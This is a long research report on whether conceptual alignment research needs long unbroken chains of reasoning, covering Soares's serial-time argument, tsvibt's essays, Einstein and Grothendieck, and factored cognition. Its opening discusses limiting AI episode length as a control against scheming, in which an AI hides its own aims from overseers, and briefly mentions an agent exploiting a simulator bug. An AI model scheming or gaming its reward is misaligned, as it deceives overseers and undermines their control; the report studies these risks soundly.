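# Does Conceptual Alignment Research Need Long Unbroken Chains of Reasoning?

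## What the question is, and three claims that are easily confused

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Some run experiments on existing systems. Others try to invent concepts, for example by defining "agent", "goal" or "correctable" precisely enough that an engineer could build on the definition. AI systems can already assist with research, and one proposal for keeping such assistants safe is to give them only brief tasks. The practical question is whether assistants limited to brief tasks could still help invent the concepts that alignment lacks.

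In this report, an *episode* is a bounded stretch of work after which the worker keeps only the written record. A session with an AI system is an episode if the next session starts from the same trained model and a page of notes. A researcher's working day is not an episode, because she remembers it the next morning.

Keeping episodes short is meant to reduce the risk of scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims and hides them from its overseers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that a schemer would need to understand its own situation, make plans and care about outcomes far in the future. A model that developers never train or run over long spans has fewer opportunities to start caring about such distant outcomes. Carlsmith also pointed out that a research field can have a distant goal without each system that contributes to it having one, though his own argument relies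 little on this point. The restriction also limits the work that AI systems can do. If inventing concepts takes long unbroken thought, researchers must either do it without AI help or relax the restriction.

### Alignment and its conceptual part

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents, states the alignment problem as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" One of its examples of failure is an agent that exploits a bug in its training simulator, and so scores well while doing something nobody wanted. In a simple game, the designer can say what she intended, but for systems more capable than their users, the question depends on concepts that are themselves unclear, such as what it means for a system to have a goal or to accept correction willingly.

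A field is *preparadigmatic* when its workers do not yet agree on its basic concepts, problems and standards of success. The word comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn and his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In Kuhn's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* summarises it, scientists in a mature field spend most of their time on "puzzle-solving", using familiar methods with a reasonable expectation of success. In an immature field, rival schools hold different theories, procedures and even metaphysical assumptions, and they spend much of their effort arguing over fundamentals. This period ends when one school solves the problems they share so impressively that the others join it. Its solution then suggests new puzzles and ways of attacking them, and gives everyone a standard for judging answers.

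*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from the alignment research group Dovetail, calls alignment preparadigmatic but says researchers broadly agree on which cluster of phenomena and problems they want a paradigm for. The label may not fit the more mathematical work, since a field closer to mathematics than to science may not have a paradigm in any clear sense, as Alex Altair and Elizabeth note in a dialogue about how chaos theory found its paradigm. Whether a problem is preparadigmatic matters here because it affects how easily the work can be handed to someone else. A page of instructions is enough for a puzzle with an agreed method and an agreed standard, but writing that page may be most of the work when the problem is preparadigmatic.

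*Agent foundations.* This is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, beliefs, goals and decisions are. The name goes back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that pursued the subject first. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced a programme by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, and an update of July 2016 gave the agenda its new title, partly to distinguish it from a second agenda that MIRI planned to run in parallel. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* gives the aim as "developing the basic conceptual tools and theory" that later engineers are most likely to need, since little is known about how the systems in question will work. The supporting papers cover six topics:

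- how an agent should model a world of which it is itself a part;
- what makes a decision a good one;
- how to reason about mathematical statements that one has neither proved nor refuted (logical uncertainty);
- how an agent can trust the reasoning of a successor more intelligent than itself (Vingean reflection);
- how to build a system that does not resist correction (corrigibility);
- how a system could learn what people value.

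The agenda's original version, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, has a section headed "Research that Cannot be Delegated". Soares has since become one of the main proponents of the view that new concepts need years of continuous thought.

Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) describes the work from day to day. Altair reads mathematics books, paces and thinks, and tries to state and prove theorems. He runs no experiments. He writes that the phenomenon he studies is real, but that he and his colleagues are still working out which mathematical objects describe it. His model is Alan Turing, who defined computation in 1936 without meeting difficulties that an experiment would have settled. A commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that humans and present-day AI models are agents to some degree, so a theory of agency should be tested against them.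 The commenter adds that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that turned out to have a neat formal definition.

That dispute is about whether agent foundations can succeed, not how long its chains of reasoning must be. But Altair's description does bear on the second question. He thinks the field already has the data it needs, and "we're lacking understanding of the information we already have". If so, the time goes into thinking rather than waiting for laboratories or slow experiments. He also begins by conceding that his ideas "are not well-communicated", which hints that some of what researchers in this field know may not be written down.

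Carlsmith sorts research by how it can be judged. In some domains, researchers can watch a single number go up or down. In what he calls normal science, people judge claims by experiments and predictions, sometimes with the help of formal proof. In conceptual research, neither experiment nor proof helps much, so people have to think about the claims and argue over them. He counts philosophy, futurism and some political debate as conceptual research, and thinks humans have a weak record of settling such questions. *Conceptual alignment work* is alignment research that seeks new concepts, framings and problem statements, and that neither experiment nor formal proof can fully judge. Carlsmith's examples include criticizing safety methods that nobody can test yet, describing possible threats, and trying to make a notion such as agency precise.

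Under this definition, a theorem in agent foundations can be conceptual work even if anyone can check its proof, because the contribution usually lies in the formalisation, and no proof establishes that a formal definition captures the intended intuitive idea. The classification can also change over time. Early proposals for having AI systems debate each other before a human judge were conceptual when they appeared, and parts of them became testable once models were good enough to take part.

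Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research concerns how people evaluate research, not how they produce it. He says explicitly that Einstein's theory of relativity, a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, does not count, because it made predictions that astronomers could test. Whether invention takes long unbroken thought is a question about production, so cases from physics or mathematics can be evidence on it, even though the ideas in them were easier to judge than most ideas in alignment. Carlsmith hopes that automating empirical alignment research first will help automate the rest. His main worry about the conceptual part is that nobody will be able to tell good output from bad, which could happen however long an AI assistant's episodes were.

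### Three claims about how the work proceeds

People who doubt that short episodes are enough tend to say that conceptual work "takes years" or requires "deep" or "sustained" thinking. These phrases can express at least three different claims.

One claim is that the work has great *serial length*, which is the number of steps that must be done in order because each depends on the one before. Serial length differs from the total amount of work. Checking a thousand invoices is a lot of work but has almost no serial length, since a thousand clerks could each check one.

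Another claim is that the work needs *continuity*, meaning that one thinker has to carry it through without handing it to somebody else or forgetting it.

Another claim is that the work depends on *private context*, which is what a researcher knows or senses about a problem but has not written down or cannot write down. It might be a feeling that a definition is slightly wrong, or a memory of why an approach that looks promising failed.

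An amateur mathematician might spend two hundred evenings on a long proof, proving one lemma (an intermediate result) each evening, with each lemma using the one before. The serial length is two hundred evenings, and helpers working at the same time could not shorten it. But she records every lemma in a notebook, with its full proof and a line about what to prove next. After the first hundred evenings, a competent friend could use the notebook to prove lemma 101. She could also continue from it herself, even if she had forgotten all her earlier work. The proof therefore requires neither continuity nor private context, despite its great serial length.

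Small changes to the story illustrate the other two claims. Suppose the notebook is complete but so intricate that a reader needs three evenings to relearn the first hundred lemmas, and every reader forgets everything after one evening. The work now needs continuity, although nothing in it is private. Or suppose the notebook records every lemma but omits the plan, because the author has only a hunch about where the proof is heading and cannot put it into words. Now the work depends on private context. This is different from needing continuity, because a student who sat beside the author for some months might pick up the hunch and finish the proof herself.

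A little arithmetic shows how the claims differ in their consequences. Let the longest chain of dependent steps have length *L*, let one episode have room for *k* steps of new work, and let writing and reading the notes at each handover cost as much as *h* steps. The work then takes *N* = *L*/*k* episodes in a row, and its total length is

*L* + (*N* − 1)*h*.

With invented figures of *L* = 10,000, *k* = 100 and *h* = 10, the relay has 100 episodes and 99 handovers. It takes 10,990 steps, about 10 percent more than the 10,000 an uninterrupted worker takes. Serial length alone can therefore make a relay slow, but it doesn't prevent the relay from finishing, and a faster worker reduces the time proportionally.

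The continuity claim, on one reading, is that *h* is large and grows as the work accumulates. Once catching up takes the whole episode, no time is left for new steps and the relay stops, however many episodes remain. The claim can also have other grounds. For example, ideas may come to a person between sittings, while she is doing something else, and nothing comparable happens to an AI system between episodes. The private-context claim is that something is lost at the handover. If each handover has a chance *p* of losing something that the rest of the work needs and nobody can reconstruct, the chance of reaching the end is (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). Over 99 handovers, that is about 37 percent for *p* = 0.01 and less than 1 percent for *p* = 0.05. This assumption is harsh, since a later worker can often rediscover what the notes left out, but it shows why a risk that hardly matters in one handover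 could matter a great deal over a hundred.

When one episode of an AI model hands a problem to the next, both have the same training, whereas a researcher who hands a problem to a colleague gives it to someone with a different education and different instincts. The next episode therefore shares any private context that comes from general skill and taste, but it has the context that came from working on this particular problem only if that is in the notes.

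### What each claim predicts

The claims lead to different expectations about short episodes, and so there are observations that could separate them.

| Claim | What to expect from short episodes | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Great serial length | A relay with good notes gets about as far as one worker does in the same number of hours. Adding assistants in parallel helps little. | Many people working on separate pieces at once finish far sooner than one person or a small team. |
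| Need for continuity | A relay falls behind a single worker even when the notes are complete. Longer episodes narrow the gap. | A relay keeps pace with a single worker over many handovers. |
| Dependence on private context | Better notes help up to a point and then stop helping. The original thinker can go on, or somebody she has taught in person, but a newcomer with only the written record cannot. | A stranger takes up the written record and makes the next advance. |

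In principle, one could vary four things separately: the number of workers, the length of each episode, the quality of the notes, and whether the person who resumes the work is the one who left it. If a relay of workers does as well as a single worker once the notes are fuller, the missing context could have been written down, and the remedy is to write more. If fuller notes don't help but longer episodes do, the problem is the time it takes to absorb the notes. There is good reason to believe that some context can't be written down only if a newcomer with full notes and ample time fails where the original thinker succeeds.

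None of the available evidence is as clean as that. Histories of discovery concern the right kind of work, but the most visible fact in them, how many years an idea took, is a poor guide to any of the three claims, because those years may include teaching, other projects, abandoned approaches and waiting. It is more useful to know whether the problem passed to someone else along the way, what the newcomer had to read, and whether the decisive step came from the person who had thought about it longest. Experiments with people working in short turns can control the length of the episode and the quality of the notes, but they use tasks that last hours.

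Results from AI systems in mathematics show how far a relay can get when a proof-checker catches mistakes. They are good evidence on serial length but weaker evidence on the rest, because conceptual work has no such checker. If one episode writes a bad framing into the notes, every later episode can inherit it, and the error may go unnoticed. Reports from researchers who use AI in conceptual work come closest to the task in question, but they rely on the researchers' own judgement of what helped. When an assistant disappoints, these reports also leave open whether its episodes were too short or it is not yet good enough at the work for their length to matter. Comparing the same model on the same problem in short and long episodes would help to separate these explanations.

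## The case that new concepts need years of continuous thought

In 2022 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued that adding people cannot speed up the part of alignment research that matters most. He was responding to researchers who made AI systems more capable and defended their work by saying it advanced alignment even more. They might claim, for example, two units of alignment progress for each unit of capability. Soares objected that such a count adds together kinds of alignment work that cannot replace each other.

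### Soares's serial-time model

In his toy model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as able as people across most kinds of thinking) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year chunks that different people can do at the same time. With perfect efficiency, 180 people would finish them in five years. In a more realistic version, 1,800 people work for ten years and a tenth of them do the job correctly half the time, which also yields 900 useful person-years. The other 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 years each. Four people can work on these in parallel, but hiring more people would not make any chunk take less than 25 years.

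The whole project therefore takes at least 25 years, whatever its budget. Suppose AGI is 26 years away, and some line of research would complete all 900 person-years of parallel work but bring AGI two years closer. The project would then fail, because the remaining chunks each take 25 years and only 24 would be left, even though the research had done nine tenths of the work in person-years. Soares says his real picture is more complicated, though he does expect serial time to be a key resource. The worry assumes that capabilities research has less of a serial bottleneck than alignment research.

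The numbers are invented, so the argument depends on which real work belongs in the serial part. Soares places the study of an existing artificial mind at the parallel end, because a very large group of people with good tools for looking inside it could each observe a little of what it does. He places the theory of minds and optimisation at the serial end, along with any work that first needs the right concepts. Much current research lies somewhere between, and he thinks it becomes more serial the more it depends on a good framework.

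Soares has two reasons for thinking that theory is so serial. First, he doubts that anything like Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, could appear unless some researcher could "retreat to a mountain lair for a handful of years" and rebuild the relevant concepts. Second, in his reading of the history of analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics, a field grows up around a framing that is subtly wrong. Its students learn enough technique to see the remaining problem clearly, and they are young enough to find a new way of looking at it. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people join. Soares considers even the 25 years in his toy model fast.

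One reply is that as AGI approaches, there will be more researchers, more money and a real system to study. Soares answers that all of this adds parallel labour, while at most a handful of serial years would remain by then. A reader objected that his examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering goes much faster with many people, as in wartime. A defender of the argument replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody yet knows what solving it would involve even in principle. Once somebody has invented the framework, many engineers could work on it at once. Another reader argued that people must know which problems are serial before they can prioritise them, and may learn this only from the results of the parallel work.

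None of this yet shows that the work needs long unbroken episodes. The model limits calendar time but has no term for how long one person works before handing over, so a 25-year chunk could be one career or a succession of five-year contracts. Soares gives a figure for the length of the chain, but not for how much extra work a handover adds or how likely it is to lose something. He also measures serial time in years of human thought, and a faster AI system might need fewer.

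The generational story counts against the need for continuity, because the person who has lived with the old framing longest is the least likely to replace it, and progress comes when she passes the framework to a student. But students absorb a framework over years, with teachers at hand, and Soares gives no reason to think a newcomer could absorb it from a page of notes. So the story is some reason to think that catching up takes a lot of time, and perhaps that teachers pass on things they have not written down.

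### Researchers who "don't stack"

Soares has also observed that alignment researchers "don't stack". Doubling the number of skilled people does not halve the time, because each able newcomer pursues a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one. This bears more directly on private context, because if a research programme were fully written down, we would expect some able newcomers to read the papers and continue the work. Few do, which suggests that the papers leave something out, such as the author's sense of which half-finished idea deserves another year.

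One participant in an online discussion of the serial-time problem guessed, from experience in academia, that two competent researchers interested in the same general topic have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of framing a new problem the same way and getting on well enough to make each other more productive. The estimate is an impression, and it combines shared understanding with personal chemistry.

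Researchers might also fail to build on each other's work for reasons other than private context. A newcomer may understand an existing programme well and think it hopeless, as we would expect from Kuhn's account of rival schools. Researchers may also get more credit for starting a direction than for finishing someone else's. And if newcomers are judged able partly because they have their own direction, the pattern partly results from how they were selected. It would help to know whether newcomers tried to continue somebody's programme and failed, or never tried.

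The observation is weak evidence about AI assistants in any case. Successive episodes of one model differ far less than two researchers do, and a user can instruct them to continue the existing direction, though they may not do it well.

### Why one concept leads to all the others

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), a former MIRI researcher, has tried to explain what makes new concepts hard to produce, using corrigibility as one example. Intuitively, a corrigible agent regards itself as incomplete and possibly flawed, and welcomes correction from outside. tsvibt (2023) points out in *A hermeneutic net for agency* that this description relies on words such as "error" and "mistaken", which bring in human intuitions about what people want. The most prominent formal tool, a utility function (a rule that scores how good each outcome is), captures some of the intended properties but loses others. Repairing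 the concept therefore requires asking what a flaw is, and then what "trying", "self" and "agent" mean, and none of these is any clearer. The essay lists about a hundred such words.

The essay uses an invented dialogue to show what can go wrong when a researcher escapes the regress by adopting a clear formal substitute. One speaker wants to build an honest AI, hoping it would report from the same point of view from which it plans, so that no plan could go unreported. When the other speaker asks how he would build it, he proposes training a separate reporter to read facts out of the AI's internal workings. Such a reporter can learn to locate the cheese in a maze because its trainers know where the cheese is and can check its answers. They cannot check answers about ideas that no human has had. The proposal is now specific enough to work on, but the speaker has not noticed that it lacks the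 comprehensiveness that made honesty attractive.

Research done in short episodes by successive workers could easily fail in this way. The formal proposal fits into a handover note, but the hope behind it is vague and hard to write down, so a later worker might inherit the proposal and be unable to see that it had missed its target. In the dialogue, though, a single thinker makes the mistake within one conversation, and a critic catches it. The essay also puts the lost intuition into a paragraph.

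Abandoning a troublesome concept often fails too, because the confusion returns under another name. The essay's main example is "wanting". A system that plans towards goals must contain something that determines those goals, whatever its designers call it.

*Non-directed conceptual founding* (tsvibt, 2022) makes the strongest argument for continuity in these essays by comparing the problem to a badly knotted ball of yarn. Someone who pulls a few strands loose tightens the knot elsewhere, so the ball looks no better. But she has learned how to loosen knots and how the strands near the surface run, and eventually she may find an end. If research on large concepts is like this, early progress consists more of what the researcher learns than of visible results. A researcher who forgot everything each evening would leave the ball as tangled as she found it, and a reviewer who demanded visible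 improvement at every step would reject most of the useful steps.

The later essay's "hermeneutic net", a plan for working on all the relevant concepts at once, assumes that much of the preparation can be written down. For each concept, somebody collects examples, intuitions, candidate formal definitions, statements that use the concept, and contradictions among those statements. Whoever then works on corrigibility finds "flaw" and "agent" ready for use. tsvibt does not promise that the plan would work, but several of these tasks look suitable for short episodes. *The possible shared Craft of deliberate Lexicogenesis* (tsvibt, 2023) also suggests that people might become better and faster at making new words by working together. tsvibt notes too that in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, many structures can be defined in terms of one another. Mathematicians share those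 definitions in writing, so the interdependence of concepts does not by itself mean that one person must hold them all.

*Draft/WIP*, a short note on working memory and intellectual progress, gives another reason why a new concept might have to form in one person's mind. A person can combine ideas into a new one only while holding them all in mind, and the mind holds about four to seven items, though whiteboards stretch this limit somewhat. The hypothesis is tentative and concerns a single act of thought, which might take minutes. It would support a need for years only if people need years to compress the component ideas enough to fit in working memory.

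### Einstein, 1907 to 1915

Einstein began to think about extending relativity to gravity in 1907, while working at the patent office in Bern, but Janssen and Renn (2015), in *History*, date his serious work on it to the years after he left the office in 1909. In 1912 he moved back to Zurich, where his former classmate Marcel Grossmann helped him with the mathematics of curved spaces. Their joint paper of 1913 presented a theory known as the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory, which Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, describes as a precursor of the final theory. It lacked the right field equations, which determine how matter curves space and time.

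That summer Einstein and his friend Michele Besso, an engineer, tested the outline theory on Mercury's orbit. The planet's closest point to the Sun shifts by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory can explain, and the outline theory accounted for only 18. In August Besso also warned that the equations failed in a rotating frame of reference, where Einstein needed them to hold. Janssen writes in *Einstein and Besso* that Einstein essentially ignored the warnings. In September 1915 he checked the rotating case again and found that Besso had been right. He published new equations that November, corrected them twice within three weeks, and explained the full 43 seconds.

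While developing general relativity, Einstein also had help from the physicists Gunnar Nordström and Adriaan Fokker, and he moved to Berlin, separated from his wife and lived through the start of a war. Caltech's *Not a Lone Genius* describes him as working on the theory "in fits and starts" and often having to begin again.

The history of Einstein's field equations is better evidence that new concepts need long chains of reasoning. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, show that the equations he published at the start of November 1915 were not new to him. He had tried them in 1912, in the notebook he kept while working with Grossmann, and had given them up because he could not make physical sense of them. While developing the outline theory, he built a general mathematical framework, and in 1915 he used it to show that the rejected equations were compatible with the conservation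 of energy and momentum. He could not use the equations until he had taken these intermediate steps. He later said that he had found the final equations by a purely mathematical principle, but Janssen and Renn consider this account highly misleading, which suggests that discoverers' memories of how they worked are not always reliable.

It is harder to say how much of the delay the problem itself required. Einstein took two years to accept Besso's warning. Besso had also proposed a way around the "hole argument", Einstein's apparent proof that equations of the correct kind were impossible. Einstein brusquely rejected the suggestion, then adopted a similar one two years later. In both cases Besso saw something that Einstein had missed, even though Einstein had worked on the problem longer. But Einstein spent part of those two years building the framework he eventually needed, so listening to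 Besso in 1913 might not have given him the theory that year.

Written records carried some results across the gap. When the mathematician David Hilbert congratulated Einstein on the speed of his Mercury calculation in November 1915, he did not know that it was a minor variation on the one in Einstein's 1913 manuscript with Besso. But the notebook did not make Einstein's reasoning clear. He used a standard technique for choosing coordinates, but treated the coordinate conditions as a fixed part of the theory instead of a convenience for a particular problem. Historians long thought he had rejected the right equations because he did not know the technique, until closer study of the notebook showed that he had used it. His assumption about the conditions is a strong form of private context, because it was so natural to him that he may not have known he was making it. It was also a mistake,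 and a successor who did not share it might have kept the right equations.

Hilbert is the closest example in this history of a newcomer resuming the work. Einstein lectured in Göttingen for a week in the summer of 1915, and by 20 November, less than five months later, Hilbert was presenting field equations of his own. Hilbert was a first-rate mathematician, and he came very close. As Janssen and Renn explain, he had chosen the mathematical quantity from which the correct equations follow. But he had also accepted Einstein's mistaken hole argument, so the page proofs of his paper include a restriction on coordinates that he dropped before publication. A fresh mind was not always enough to find the error. When Einstein was stuck that year, he told the young astronomer Erwin Freundlich that his own mind was "in a deep rut" and asked him to find the fault, but Freundlich could not.

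### Grothendieck and his correspondents

Algebraic geometry is the study of the shapes that polynomial equations define. In the late 1950s and 1960s, Grothendieck rebuilt it around a more general kind of object, the scheme. Much of the evidence about how he did so comes from his letters to the mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre, which Schneps reviews in *The Grothendieck-Serre Correspondence*.

Some of Grothendieck's working life fits the picture of a mathematician thinking in isolation. He worked through the night for most of his life. In Kansas in 1955, he wanted to teach homological algebra but could not get a new book on the subject, so he worked out its contents himself, and his notes grew into one of his most influential papers. Schneps writes that by August 1958, about three and a half years after the first letter, the theory of schemes was "already astonishingly complete in his head".

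The idea of schemes had come from other people, however. Several mathematicians, including Serre, had been discussing it since about 1954, and Grothendieck mentioned it only in passing in his early letters. When he was stuck on a proof, he asked Serre first. In April 1963, for example, he knew what properties certain quantities should have but could not define them. He wrote to Serre, who found within days that an existing construction would supply them. Evidently, one of them could send the other a well-specified subquestion and get an answer back.

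Other people could also do much of the writing. Grothendieck sent Serre a rough report on his generalisation of the Riemann–Roch theorem, a classical result about curves. Serre ran a seminar on it in Princeton, and he and Armand Borel published the proof in 1958. Grothendieck sent Jean Dieudonné masses of notes to turn into a treatise. From 1960 he presented new work in a seminar and relied on many students and colleagues to write it up.

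Grothendieck's other ideas were harder to pass on. In 1964 he wrote to Serre about "motives", objects meant to lie behind several different theories of the same shapes. He had a fairly precise sense of how they should behave, but could not define them. Serre, who had worked closely with him for a decade, replied that he had few or no comments. Schneps writes that after Grothendieck broke with the mathematical world in 1970, basically nobody except perhaps Pierre Deligne could grasp his vision as a whole and see how to advance it. We would expect this if the programme depended on private context.

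But Grothendieck was stuck as well. In August 1965 he wrote to Serre about the main obstacle and admitted that he had no ideas, and the conjectures he stated in that letter are still open. So it is not clear that the handover stopped the work. Deligne finished proving the Weil conjectures, which had first inspired the work on schemes, by bypassing the missing step in a way that Grothendieck disliked. Someone other than the originator could therefore complete the work, but Deligne had learned the programme from Grothendieck in person, so his success does not show that a stranger could have done the same from the written record.

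### How far the argument reaches

The toy model and the mountain lair are most persuasive as arguments about serial length, and Einstein's three years between writing down the equations and being able to use them are a real example of it. The "don't stack" observation and the fate of motives give some support to private context, but both have other plausible explanations. Continuity has the least historical support, because the generational story is evidence against it and other people supplied important steps in both of Soares's examples. The best argument for continuity is the knotted yarn, but it describes how the work feels and has not been tested against a relay of researchers.

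Even so, Einstein and Grothendieck passed calculations, subquestions and drafts to others, but each kept deciding for years what to try next. Neither history shows whether a series of workers could make those decisions from notes alone.

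## The case that the work can be divided into short steps

The opposing view grew out of a problem in supervising AI systems. Developers can train a system when they have a clear metric or when people can easily judge its output. They have neither for open-ended questions, such as what could go wrong if a company deploys a certain AI system. Andreas Stuhlmüller, president and founder of the nonprofit Ought, wanted to make machine learning useful for such questions by studying how people tackle them. If a system reasoned in small written steps, people could check the steps even when they could not judge the final answer.

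Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes breaking sophisticated reasoning "into many small and mostly independent tasks". The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can divide hard thinking in general this way, so that someone who knows nothing of the whole can solve each piece. If that is true of conceptual alignment work, doing it in short episodes is not a great handicap.

### A tree of people with little time

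In the design Stuhlmüller presented in 2018, a worker opens a workspace containing one question and spends perhaps 15 minutes on it. She can answer it or write subquestions, which go to other workers in their own workspaces. She never sees how they reach their answers. Because everyone leaves so soon, nobody can build up an unrecorded understanding of the project as it goes on. Safety researchers like short AI episodes for a similar reason.

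Workers can ask each other questions about long texts. A worker who wants to know why the hero of a novel crashed his car cannot paste the whole novel into her question, but she can include a pointer to it, and the next worker opens only the parts needed to answer.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sat on Ought's board, had described an idealised version in January 2016. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano named this *HCH*, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He called it the most precise definition he knew of a person's "enlightened judgment", but added that it had plenty of problems.

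If each copy asks two subquestions, the number of copies doubles at every level, so nobody could run a deep tree with real people. Christiano planned to train an AI model to imitate the answers of a small tree, build the next tree out of copies of that model, and repeat. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, each simulated person would work for only about a day, because nobody could collect enough training examples of people working for a month.

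Stuhlmüller's easiest examples are arithmetic. A worker can multiply two large numbers by asking for several smaller products and adding them up, or estimate an unfamiliar quantity by asking for upper and lower bounds on its components. He also points out that the workers could carry out any algorithm, since they could follow the rules of a programming language one step at a time. They would therefore fail at a problem only if they could not find the right program by combining short tasks.

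In research, though, most of the work is finding the program. Stuhlmüller proposes dividing that work too. The first subquestion can be "What approach should we take?", with its own tree of workers, and another tree can consider how to look for approaches. He expected such reasoning about reasoning to matter more than any clever division that one worker thought of directly. But someone still has to make progress on the higher-level question within 15 minutes, and he left how often people can do that to be tested by experiment.

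### Trees and chains

HCH is a tree, whereas the notebook proof and the relay described earlier are chains, in which each worker reads the notes, does some work and passes the notes on. Suppose every worker in a tree has 15 minutes and asks two subquestions at once, down to ten levels below the first worker. The tree contains 2,047 workers but can finish in 2 hours and 45 minutes, because workers on the same level work at the same time. A chain of 2,047 workers would need about 512 hours.

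The tree saves this time only if somebody can see how to divide the problem before anyone has solved it. A chain doesn't require this foresight, because the fortieth worker can decide that the first 39 were asking the wrong question, provided she can absorb what they wrote. A worker deep in a tree usually cannot, since she sees only her own subquestion and may not know what it is for.

That makes chains better suited to conceptual alignment work, at least at the start. As tsvibt's example of corrigibility showed, defining one concept soon requires several others that are equally unclear. If a worker split "What is corrigibility?" into "What is a flaw?" and "What is an agent?", the two answers might not fit together, because each depends on choices made in the other.

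Even if each episode of work must be short, episodes can form a chain, in which each worker continues from the previous worker's notes, as well as a tree, in which a question is split into subquestions. Most criticism of factored cognition is about trees, so it applies to AI assistants only if it would also apply to a chain of workers who leave good notes.

### Work that has to go in order

Some problems are hard to divide into a tree of subtasks for a mathematical reason. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with Sudoku. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so extra people have little to do.

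Their formal definition uses networks of simple logic gates arranged in layers. The gates in one layer work simultaneously, so the number of layers measures how many steps must happen in order. A problem is *parallel* if networks can solve it for inputs of size *N* with the number of layers growing no faster than a fixed power of log *N* and the number of gates per layer growing no faster than a fixed power of *N*. Otherwise the problem is *inherently serial*.

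One example is Rule 110, a system in which a row of cells, each on or off, determines the next row. A cell's new state depends only on its own previous state and those of its two neighbours, so a table of eight rules describes the whole system. Yet Rule 110 can imitate any computer program. Complexity theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems computers can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial. If so, no general method can predict a distant row without working through a long series of steps.

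Liu and colleagues note that their argument concerns the hardest instances of a problem, and that a parallel method may solve most of the instances people meet, or give an answer accurate enough to use. Width can also replace depth, but it may have to grow exponentially. Stuhlmüller accepted exponentially large trees because he intended to have a trained model approximate them, not to run them in full. Liu and colleagues' paper gives a reason to doubt that this would always work. A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot solve inherently serial problems in general in a single pass. It has to generate intermediate steps one after another, and a model that imitated a deep tree would often have to do the same.

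Nobody has shown that inventing a concept is inherently serial in this sense. The definition covers problems with a specified input and a correct answer, and "find a good notion of agency" has neither. The paper does show that Soares's distinction between serial and parallel work is respectable, and that adding assistants could fail for reasons unrelated to their talent.

### Stopping and resuming

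Rule 110 also shows why serial work does not have to be continuous. Suppose a row has 1,000 cells, arranged in a ring so that every cell has two neighbours. Someone who has computed a million rows can write down the latest one and stop. That takes 1,000 ones and zeros, the same as it would after ten rows. Someone else can then compute the next row from that page and the eight rules, without seeing any of the earlier rows.

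A step takes more work when part of the record is missing. Liu and colleagues describe a model that predicts the next frame of a video. If the model tracks every object's position and motion, predicting the next frame takes little computation. If it loses track of a ball that rolls behind a wall, it must go back to the last moment when it had reliable information and work forward again.

The *state* of a piece of work is everything about it so far that affects what to do next. People who expect short episodes to work and people who don't can agree that conceptual research is serial. They disagree about how large its state is and whether anyone can write it down. In Rule 110, the current row is the whole state, so the earlier rows don't matter. The state of a research project includes some of its history, such as which approaches failed and why. Einstein's notebook preserved the equations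 he would need three years later, but not a clear account of why he dropped them.

A hypothetical project shows how much the size of the state matters. The project needs 100 hours of new thinking, done in 60-minute episodes, and each worker spends the last 5 minutes writing notes. If reading the notes also always takes 5 minutes, each episode has 50 minutes left for new thinking, and the project takes 120 episodes.

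Now suppose that reading takes 5 minutes in the first episode and grows by half a minute with each later episode. Episode *n* then has 50 − (*n* − 1)/2 useful minutes. The hundredth episode has half a minute, and the next has none, so the relay can go no further. The episodes add up to 2,525 minutes of new thinking, or about 42 hours, and about three quarters of that comes from the first 50.

| What changes | What happens |
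|---|---|
| Reading always takes 5 minutes | The project takes 120 episodes, or 120 hours |
| Reading time grows by half a minute per episode | It stops after 100 episodes with about 42 hours of thinking done |
| The same, but every tenth episode goes to rewriting the notes so that reading takes 5 minutes again | It takes 138 episodes, or 138 hours |
| Episodes last two hours, and reading time grows by a full minute per episode | It takes 96 episodes, or 192 hours |

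The last case assumes that a two-hour episode leaves twice as much for later workers to read. Longer episodes rescue the project, but rewriting the notes also rescues it and takes less effort. The outcome depends on whether somebody can keep shortening the notes.

Mathematics suggests that people can often condense earlier work without losing what matters. A student learns calculus in far less time than it took to invent, because later authors dropped the false starts and found better definitions. Stuhlmüller's pointers also help, since a short note can refer to long ones that most workers never open. But whoever shortens the notes has to judge what later workers will need, which people in a preparadigmatic field disagree about, and a detail that looks like clutter may hint at a better framing. The relay with rewritten notes condenses them 13 times. If each rewrite had a 5 percent chance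 of losing something indispensable, the relay would have about an even chance of finishing with everything it needed.

### Yudkowsky's one-day workers

In 2018 Yudkowsky put a version of this problem to Christiano. He imagined many copies of one agent, each of which runs for at most a day in total. The agent is clever, but it starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky asked how a system of such agents could invent *Hessian-free optimisation*, a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which describe how a slope changes.

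He chose this example because he saw no everyday comparison that could replace the mathematics. Acceleration gives people some feeling for a second derivative, but he doubted that any metaphor could explain the whole method well enough for an engineer who did not know calculus to use it. Even if such a metaphor existed, he thought someone who did not understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. The agents therefore seem to need an understanding of calculus that none of them lives long enough to acquire.

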